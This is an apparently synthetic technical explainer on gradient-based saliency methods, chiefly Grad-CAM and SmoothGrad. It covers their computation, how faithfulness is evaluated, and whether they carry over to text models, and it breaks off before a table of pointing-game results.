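# Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on image and text models: whether their gains carry over to language and sequence data, and why results differ

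## What the maps are and how their quality is judged

A neural network's calculations don't show why it classified an image or text as it did. A saliency map partly explains the output for one input by giving each part of that input (a pixel, a region, a word) a score for how much the output depends on it. People usually view the scores as a heat map over the image or text. Many methods for making these maps use gradients, which the software for training networks already computes.

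Two of the best-known methods for making these maps came out of image recognition. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that marks, in coarse blocks, the regions behind a classification. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced one that removes much of the speckle from finer maps. Researchers have since tried both on language models and other sequence models, with mixed results. Understanding those results requires knowing what each method computes and what people mean when they call one map better than another.

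### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier gives each class a score, or logit, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Gradient maps are usually computed from the score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the reason when describing how to generate images that maximise a class score. A class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, whereas its score concerns that class alone.

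The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to the input. For each input value, it is the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes slightly. Take a classifier with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1) for every image, so the map shows the first pixel as three times as important as the second. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image its score is approximately linear, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the magnitude of each entry of w as a measure of importance, as with the weights of a linear model. A colour pixel has three values, and they kept the largest of the three magnitudes. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

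Suppose now that the first pixel has the value 0.1 and the second 0.9. The score is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and the second pixel supplies three quarters of it, although its gradient is smaller. Multiplying each gradient value by its input value gives (0.3, 0.9), a map known as gradient × input. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the gradient a measure of sensitivity and the product a measure of what each input contributes. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that the product is zero for any pixel with the value 0, however much the network depends on it. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

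Both quantities fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, yet the whole output is due to x. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

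IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, the full change. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations in most of their cases, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. The choice of baseline also matters a good deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites work in which replacing a zero baseline with an average one flipped the sign of most scores for the same model and input.

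### Pixels and words

A pixel's brightness can rise by a hundredth and the result is still an image, usually indistinguishable from the original. Words have no in-between values. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The English–German model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) had about 37,000 tokens and gave each one 512 numbers. With embeddings of that size, the class score has no derivative with respect to the word "terrible" itself, only 512 derivatives with respect to the numbers that represent it.

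A small step away from an embedding generally lands on a vector that belongs to no word, so the gradient describes the network's behavior on inputs that no text can produce. Baselines have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that a black image is a valid input to an image classifier but an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model. They used the zero embedding anyway, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word with no importance would, in the limit, have a vector of zero.

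A text map must also reduce the 512 numbers for each word to one score. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings have two numbers, a word's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and its gradient is (3, −4). The length of the gradient vector, its L2 norm, is 5. The sum of the absolute values, its L1 norm, is 7. The dot product of gradient and embedding, which is the form of gradient × input that Bastings and Filippova describe, is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses another convention for gradient × input, multiplying entry by entry and then taking the L2 norm, which here gives about 3.4. The same word with the same gradient can therefore look important or get a score of zero, depending on the method.

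A norm discards the sign, so it cannot separate a word that raises the class score from one that lowers it. A dot product keeps the sign, but large positive and negative parts can cancel. Image maps also need a reduction, but only from three colour values, so the choice of reduction can change the result much more for text. Two papers can use "gradient × input" for different quantities on text. Which score works best is an empirical question, which experiments test by planting a known shortcut in the training text.

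### Three kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes the same weighted sum at every location. The outputs of one filter form a feature map, a grid with the same layout as the image. In deeper layers the grids get coarser and each cell draws on a larger patch, but the top-left cell still corresponds to the top left of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 × 14 cells. Convolution also works on text, where filters slide along the sentence and combine a few neighbouring tokens at a time, so linking distant words takes several layers.

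A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state, its running memory, from the previous state and the current token. In a 200-word review, the first word's influence must persist through about 200 updates to reach the final state, and the gradient must pass back through the same updates.

Transformers replace step-by-step processing with attention. In each layer, every position computes a weighted average of information from the other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Any two positions are one step apart, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that gradients can therefore flow between distant words without passing through intermediate states. In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

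Because of this free mixing, the vector at position seven in a deep layer may no longer represent token seven, which is a problem for anyone making a map. Bastings and Filippova raise this as an objection to treating attention weights as explanations, since the representations being weighted may already contain information from other words. The same objection applies to any method that reads off a deep layer and assumes that positions there still line up with positions in the input.

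### Why Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad do not belong together

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both use gradients, so writers often group them, but their computations have little in common. Sarpong and Commey discuss them in a single chapter, although one of their summary tables gives Grad-CAM's family a separate row.

SmoothGrad computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, repeats this for many copies of the input with random noise added, and averages the results. It returns one value for every input value. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes how Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, uses the gradient there to weight that layer's feature maps, and adds the weighted maps together. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between recognising things like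 object parts and recording where they are.

| Method | Differentiates the class score with respect to | What it does with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the input | uses it directly, usually its magnitude |
| Gradient × input | the input | multiplies it by the input value |
| Integrated Gradients | the input, at points between a baseline and the input | averages it, then multiplies by the difference from the baseline |
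| SmoothGrad | the input, at many noisy copies | averages it |
| Grad-CAM | the activations of a deep layer | averages it per feature map and uses the averages as weights |

The methods can therefore succeed or fail separately. SmoothGrad should help where the plain gradient changes sharply with tiny changes in the input and where noisy copies of the input are still reasonable inputs. On text, the noise is added to the embeddings, as in the formula that *GrAInS* (2025) gives for large language models, and it is much less clear than with photographs that the noisy copies are reasonable. Grad-CAM should help where a deep layer holds information about the class in a layout that matches the input. A convolutional image classifier meets both sets of conditions. A text transformer might meet only one set, or neither, so a failure of Grad-CAM on such a model is no evidence about SmoothGrad.

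### Cleaner, more plausible, more faithful

A claim that one method's maps are better can mean that they look cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps largely by eye, for what they called visual coherence, arguing that no correct map existed to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the speckle in the plain gradient might be real, because a network could depend on pixels scattered across the image. In that case, a cleaner map would be less accurate.

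Plausibility is how convincing a map is to a person. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the usual proxy on text is agreement with the words that human annotators highlighted. For images, a common check is whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. A very clean map can do badly on such checks. Selvaraju and colleagues show this for guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Its outlines are crisp but nearly the same whether the class in question is the cat or the dog.

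Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged language researchers to distinguish it from plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the map. Comparing maps with boxes or annotators' highlights has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a map that marks both the butterfly and the leaf in a photograph. A box around the butterfly counts the leaf as an error, but the leaf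 may well have helped the network. Sun compared three kinds of text highlight and found a trade-off between plausibility, measured by agreement with annotators, and one standard measure of faithfulness.

"What the model actually used" is still vague. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that someone could check. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions (masking a word, say) and a tolerance, and they set two conditions:

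- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within the tolerance, how much the output changes when someone carries out the intervention.
- **Validity:** the altered inputs are of a kind that the model's training covered.

Gradient maps can do badly on agreement because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the reader usually wants to know what would happen without the word. In the two-pixel linear classifier, gradient × input correctly predicts that blanking the second pixel lowers the score by 0.9. In the levelled-off function of Sundararajan and colleagues, it predicts no change when the output actually falls by 1. Real networks lie somewhere between these two cases, and a user can't easily tell where.

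Few networks train on inputs with pieces missing, so few maps of existing networks can satisfy the validity condition. The definition favors its proposers' own language model, which trains on masked text. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that strict yes-or-no standards would fail every method, and had asked for degrees of faithfulness instead. The definition's tolerance allows for degrees of agreement, but validity is still yes or no as written. A tester could still measure how far an altered input is from the training data.

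### Removing the top-ranked parts

Most tests of faithfulness remove the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls. For images, this gives a deletion curve, which plots the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed. An insertion curve does the reverse, starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the top-ranked pixels first. A good map makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly.

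On text, the corresponding measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the map ranks "wonderful" first. If removing that word lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. If keeping only "wonderful" gives a probability of 0.93, sufficiency is the drop of 0.02. Lower sufficiency scores are better.

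A photograph with blacked-out patches, or a review reduced to one word, is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing parts were important. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altered data from those of a faulty model or a faulty map, so they argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms.

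Results also vary with the details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed pieces, the value that replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted or the true class. With text, a tester must also choose whether to delete a word, set its embedding to zero or replace it with a mask token. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on a single measure.

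A removal test can mislead even when the altered input looks natural. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. Removing one at a time leaves the verdict unchanged, so neither word appears to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption behind heat maps in general, that different parts of the input contribute independently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a separate problem with insertion and deletion scores on images, which measure whether the altered image produces the right output but not whether it does so through the same internal computation as the original.

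There are partial fixes for the mismatch between the altered inputs and the data the network was trained on. Sun describes a milder test for text, which perturbs the tokens' representations but leaves the words in place, so the input stays closer to normal text. Retraining the network on the altered inputs removes more of the mismatch, but it requires training a new network for every point on the curve.

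## SmoothGrad on image classifiers

Smilkov and colleagues first examined how the plain gradient behaves around a single photograph. They added a little random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved from the original to the noisy version in tiny steps. The two versions look identical to a person, and the classifier gave the right label at every step. Yet the gradient at one pixel changed sharply along the way, even relative to the largest gradient value in the whole image. A map could therefore rank the pixel highly at one point on this path but not at a point just beside it.

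Their remedy was to average the gradient map M over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is random noise from the normal distribution N(0, σ²)

The user chooses the number of copies n and the standard deviation of the noise, σ.

### The 2017 experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on two convolutional networks: Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the large labelled ImageNet collection, and a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They expressed the noise as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. On Inception, noise of 10% to 20% gave sharp maps that still followed the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. The maps grew smoother with more noisy copies but changed little beyond 50. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar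 settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on objects against a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For photographs containing two objects, the researchers subtracted one class's map from the other's and judged that SmoothGrad separated the objects best. Averaging over noisy copies of an image also improved the maps from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, and combining this with averaging worked better than either alone.

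Visual comparisons depend on how the maps are drawn. For photographs, the researchers displayed the absolute value of the gradient, because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. MNIST digits are always white, so the sign is informative there. The researchers also capped each map at its 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

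Smilkov et al. conjectured, with some evidence, that the speckle comes from meaningless local variations in the gradient. They thought it possible that random noise simply affects some textures more than others, which might also explain the larger gains on uniform backgrounds. They left open whether the method would work for other architectures and tasks.

### How much noise is enough

A function of one variable shows what the averaging does. Take f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), a straight line with small ripples, each about 0.06 long. It climbs by roughly 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11. A gradient map would give a score of 11 at x = 0 and about −9 at x = 0.03.

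Averaging the slope over normal noise shrinks the ripple term by a factor of e^(−(100σ)²/2):

| Noise σ | Ripple left in the slope | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±10 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.01 | about ±6 | about −5 to 7 |
| 0.03 | about ±0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 0.05 | almost none | 1 |

Noise much narrower than a ripple does little, while noise of about half a ripple's length removes nearly all of the swing. The noise therefore has to be wide enough to smooth out the fluctuations, but still leave an input that the model can handle. If x is only meaningful between 0 and 1, noise of 0.5 around x = 0.5 puts almost a third of the copies out of range, and the average then includes slopes from regions where the function's behaviour is arbitrary. SmoothGrad needs a noise level that meets both requirements. Such a level seems to exist for photographs, since people still recognise a picture with 10%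 noise.

The averages in the table assume unlimited copies. With σ = 0.05 and 50 copies, the estimate is 1, give or take about 1, because the individual slopes vary by about 7 and the error falls with the square root of the number of copies. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof of the same rate for SmoothGrad in general. The advice to stop at 50 copies is based on what people notice in a picture, and the underlying values may still be some way from converging.

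Which slope is more faithful depends on the size of the change. The slope of 11 at x = 0 correctly predicts that a step of 0.001 raises f by about 0.011. The averaged slope of 1 is much better for a step of 0.5, which raises f by 0.47.

### What the average computes

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad approaches the integral of the gradient over all points around x, weighted by the normal density of the noise. This is a convolution, the operation that blurs a photograph, but here it blurs across the space of possible images and does not mix neighbouring pixels within a map. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that the width of the noise alone determines the map that the average approaches, and that extra copies only bring the estimate closer to it. The order of differentiation and convolution can also be swapped,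 so the smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed class score.

SmoothGrad therefore describes a second model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy versions of that image. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. If a program takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. In the ripple example, the average of the absolute slopes is about 6.4, although the smoothed function has a slope of 1. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does not cause this problem.

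Averaging helps much less with saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With noise of 0.5 around x = 2, its average slope is about 0.02, because only the few noisy copies that land on the rising part have a nonzero slope.

### Where the speckle comes from

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses for the speckle in saliency maps. The speckle may accurately show what the network uses, the gradient may fluctuate meaninglessly, or saturation may hide the important features. SmoothGrad rests on the second hypothesis, which has a plausible mechanism. Many image networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them.

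Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the jumps in the gradient worsen as networks get deeper. They built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLUs in each layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually between neighbouring inputs, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

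Their proof counts active paths, which are the paths through the network on which every ReLU is on. The gradient is a sum over these paths. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. The two inputs then share half of their active units at each layer and 1/2^L of their active paths after L layers. The correlation between their gradients falls at the same rate, to below 0.001 after ten layers.

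A residual connection is a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. Signals on the shortcut bypass the ReLUs, so different inputs keep more paths in common. Without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of inputs, residual connections slow the fall in correlation to (3/4)^L. With it, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network, this formula gives a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also shrinks each layer's contribution tenfold. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The structure in the gradients quickly disappeared with depth in the plain version but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual version.

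These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measured the fine detail in a map by its average spatial frequency, which is high when values change abruptly from pixel to pixel. Depth had little effect and residual connections only a slight one, while batch normalisation added a good deal of fine detail. They noted the tension with the earlier work but did not resolve it.

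Part of the tension may arise because Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of different inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues compared neighbouring pixels within one map. A map can be speckled yet hardly change from one noisy copy of the input to the next, in which case SmoothGrad will not clean it.

Strided convolution produces this kind of speckle. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) over a 16 × 16 image. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is a regular pattern of 1s and −1s. Because the operation is linear, this pattern is the same for every image, and averaging over any number of noisy copies does not change it.

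In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the speckle in real networks to striding and max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient flows back to only one position. In ResNet50, a widely used residual network, the amount of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, which suggests that the architecture is a cause, and the jumps shrank when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. Their method, FORGrad, filters fine detail out of the gradient map directly.

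They scored the maps by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, on 1,280 ImageNet photographs:

| Map on ResNet50 | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

SmoothGrad improved the score, the filter improved it more, and the two together did best, as one would expect if they remove different kinds of speckle. However, the filter had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its strength to maximise this score on a separate set of images. SmoothGrad was also far slower, taking 47 seconds per hundred images, compared with 0.8 for the plain gradient.

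Mehrpanah and colleagues defend the remaining hypothesis, that the speckle accurately reflects the model. They argue that fine detail in the gradient reflects a network's real reliance on fine detail in the image, and that smoothing creates an "explanation gap" between the map and the model. When they trained networks with a rounded version of the ReLU, the plain gradient maps lost about half their fine detail without any averaging, but these networks were also less accurate after long training.

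Their measure of the gap can't settle the matter, because it is only the change in the amount of fine detail. The plain gradient scores a perfect zero by definition, and a method that removes speckle is penalised whether or not the speckle was meaningful. Muzellec and colleagues tested the speckle's importance more directly by using the gradient to predict how the network's output responds to small changes in the image. The gradient predicted almost as well with the fine detail filtered out, which is decent evidence that much of the speckle is dispensable for the networks they tried.

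### Noise outside the pixel range

SmoothGrad adds noise with the same standard deviation to every pixel, but pixel values have fixed limits. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes a mid-grey pixel out of range about 1% of the time and a black pixel half the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 noisy copies of each. Every photograph had some pixels out of range, as were 12.62% of all the noisy pixel values. They argue that these values leave a residue in the map that averaging more copies cannot remove.

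Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = dᵢ / (√2 × erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here dᵢ is the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is the share of noisy values that should stay within the range. At the recommended c = 0.95, σᵢ is about 0.45 × dᵢ, which is 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.045 for a pixel at 0.9, and zero for a pure black or white pixel. The rule depends on pixels having a fixed range, which word embeddings lack.

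AdaptGrad produced sparser maps than SmoothGrad on three convolutional networks. On VGG16, for example, AdaptGrad scored 0.561 on a standard measure of sparseness, while SmoothGrad scored 0.533. SmoothGrad scored below even the plain gradient (0.542), which is odd for a method known for cleaner maps. This suggests that averaging removes isolated specks and spreads what is left more evenly.

Sparseness does not measure faithfulness, however, and Zhou and colleagues did not run deletion tests. AdaptGrad keeps noisy pixel values in range, but it also adds much less noise to pixels near the limits, so the comparison does not show that the invalid values caused the residue. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller noise may leave more of the original speckle.

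### When smoothing helps

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps stay similar when a network is retrained on different data. They split ImageNet in two, trained a ResNet50 on each half, and compared the two networks' maps for the same photographs. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels rose from 6% with the plain gradient to only 12% with SmoothGrad, using 15% noise and 100 noisy copies of each photograph.

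They also proved upper bounds on two kinds of error. As the noise level σ grows, the bound on the difference between retrained networks shrinks, while the bound on the distance from the original gradient rises in proportion to σ, so the right amount of noise depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a particular network wants that network's own gradient, including its quirks, while a medical researcher looking for signs of disease in scans wants the features any well-trained network would pick out and can accept more smoothing.

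SmoothGrad's effect also depends on the model's architecture. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it reduced their measure of fine detail from 0.390 to 0.286 on a plain convolutional network, but only from 0.263 to 0.247 on ResNet50. The measure barely changed on ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches, falling from 0.222 to 0.221.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found otherwise with different measures. They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. One score was how often the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object, which a random point does 61% of the time. Another was the share of the map's total weight inside the object's exact outline, where a random map gets 0.18. A third was how much the map changes under small changes to the image. The results for four of the networks,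 with the plain gradient first and SmoothGrad second, were:

| Network | Highest point in box | Weight inside outline | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.82 → 0.97 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.77 → 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 2.69 → 0.70 |
| Swin-B (transformer with local attention) | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
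| MobileViT (hybrid of the two) | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.28 |

SmoothGrad improved the first and third scores on all eight networks. The third was almost guaranteed to improve, since an average over noisy copies changes less when the image changes. The outline score is harder to raise by chance, and SmoothGrad barely improved it on ResNet-50 but clearly improved it on ViT-B/16. On the transformer, it shifted the map's weight towards the object but left the map about as grainy as before by the frequency measure. Cleaner maps and better-located maps are therefore separate gains, which the 2017 comparison by eye could not distinguish. Both location scores, however, are tests of plausibility.

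The noise level σ remains a weak point. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show that different choices of σ can give inconsistent explanations of the same prediction. They propose a procedure for choosing a standard level and a way of combining maps across several levels. Most users still use the range that Smilkov and colleagues chose in 2017 by looking at one network's maps.

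## Grad-CAM on image classifiers

Grad-CAM avoids most of the speckle that SmoothGrad is meant to average out, because it does not backpropagate all the way to the pixels. Its maps are much coarser as a result.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

The network first processes the image as usual, which produces a set of feature maps Aᵏ at the chosen layer and a score y for each class. Selvaraju and colleagues then make the map for one class in four steps:

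1. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradient over all Z cells of a feature map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)
4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image by interpolation.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first map has a 4 in the top left cell, the second has a 2 in the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. If the gradients average 0.5 over the first map and −1 over the second, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the top left and −1 × 2 = −2 in the bottom right. The last part of step 3 changes the −2 to zero, leaving only the 2 in the top left. If the class is "cat", the second feature map might respond to dogs' muzzles, which lower the score for "cat".

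The averaging in step 2 comes from an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only on networks that average each final feature map into one number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In such a network, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell of map k, where wₖ is the map's weight in the sum. Averaging these identical gradients loses no information, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a method that also worked, without retraining, on networks such as VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers between its last feature maps and its output. In these networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging then loses information.

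The score y can be any number that the network computes from the image. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for captions and for answers to questions about photographs. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, one model's map for "red" covered the red lower part and its map for "yellow" covered the cap. These models used an LSTM to process language, but the maps covered only the image, not the words.

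### Why a deep layer helps

Grad-CAM gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so it can separate a cat from a dog only if the feature maps already do. Suppose a shallow filter responds to edges, with an activation of 3 in one cell on the cat and 3 in one cell on the dog. The gradient of the "cat" score is 1 in the first cell and −0.6 in the second. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a weight of 0.2, so both animals get a value of 0.6. A deep filter that responds only to cats' faces is zero on the dog, so a positive weight marks the cat alone. Deep layers contain such filters. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) found units that respond to particular objects in a network trained to recognise scenes.

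The cells of a deep convolutional layer also still correspond to places in the image, which a transformer's need not. The patch of the image that a cell depends on is called its receptive field. These figures for VGG-16 and an image 224 pixels wide show how the patches grow with depth:

| Layer | Grid | Largest possible patch (pixels) | Measured patch (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block, last convolution | 56 × 56 | 40 | 25 |
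| Fourth block, last convolution | 28 × 28 | 92 | 54 |
| Fifth block, last convolution | 14 × 14 | 196 | 104 |

The sizes and strides of the filters determine the largest possible patches (*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). The patches measured in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) are about half as wide. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), pixels near the centre of a patch have far more influence than those at its edge, and this influence falls off like a normal distribution.

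A Grad-CAM map can look more precise than it is, because the cells of the last layer are 16 pixels apart but each one depends on a patch about 104 pixels wide, nearly half the width of the image. A bright cell means that something in that patch raised the score, but it may be some distance from the centre. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) addresses this by enlarging each cell into a blurred spot as wide as its measured receptive field, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels on VGG-16.

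Selvaraju and colleagues checked by eye how layer depth affects Grad-CAM maps. On VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, the maps located a cat progressively worse at shallower layers. On a 200-layer residual network, the maps were good throughout the last group of layers but did not isolate the right animal in earlier groups, where the grids are finer.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, measured the same effect on seven convolutional networks. They joined four photographs of different classes into one image and recorded how much of the map for one class fell on that class's photograph. Grad-CAM did poorly at every depth except near the final layer.

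They also applied gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to the final layer's activations instead of the pixels, and both then located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. So much of Grad-CAM's lead over pixel-level methods comes from the choice of layer, and little from the weighting formula. Coarser maps also help. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels and then heavily blurred did better than Grad-CAM at the final layer, but blurring did not help gradient × input on networks with batch normalisation.

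A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells for about 50,000 pixels, and the maps are worst for thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed bicycles, which they attributed to the coarse grid. For finer detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by the one from guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, combines the sharp lines of guided backpropagation with the class-specific regions of Grad-CAM.

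### Locating objects

The main test of Grad-CAM in 2016 was locating objects in ImageNet photographs with a network trained only on class labels. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An image counted as an error if the network's top predicted class was wrong or the box overlapped too little with the true one.

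| Method | Error, first guess | Error, best of five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| Plain gradient on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% |

VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images, and these count as errors whatever the map shows. Among the images it classified correctly, the Grad-CAM box was right about 62% of the time and the plain gradient's box about 56%. The plain gradient's boxes were made with GrabCut, an algorithm that expands a rough marking into an object's outline, so these figures compare whole procedures, not just the maps.

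Removing negative values lowered the first-guess error from 74.98% to 59.65% in a version of the test that used a single crop of each photograph. Using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average made almost no difference (59.96%).

Selvaraju and colleagues also checked where each map's highest point fell, a test known as the pointing game. They changed the rules so that a map could also score by correctly showing that a predicted class was absent, and Grad-CAM beat c-MWP by 70.58% to 60.30%. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later ran the original game on two standard photo collections and included a useful baseline, which is always to point at the centre of the image. The hit rates, in per cent, were:

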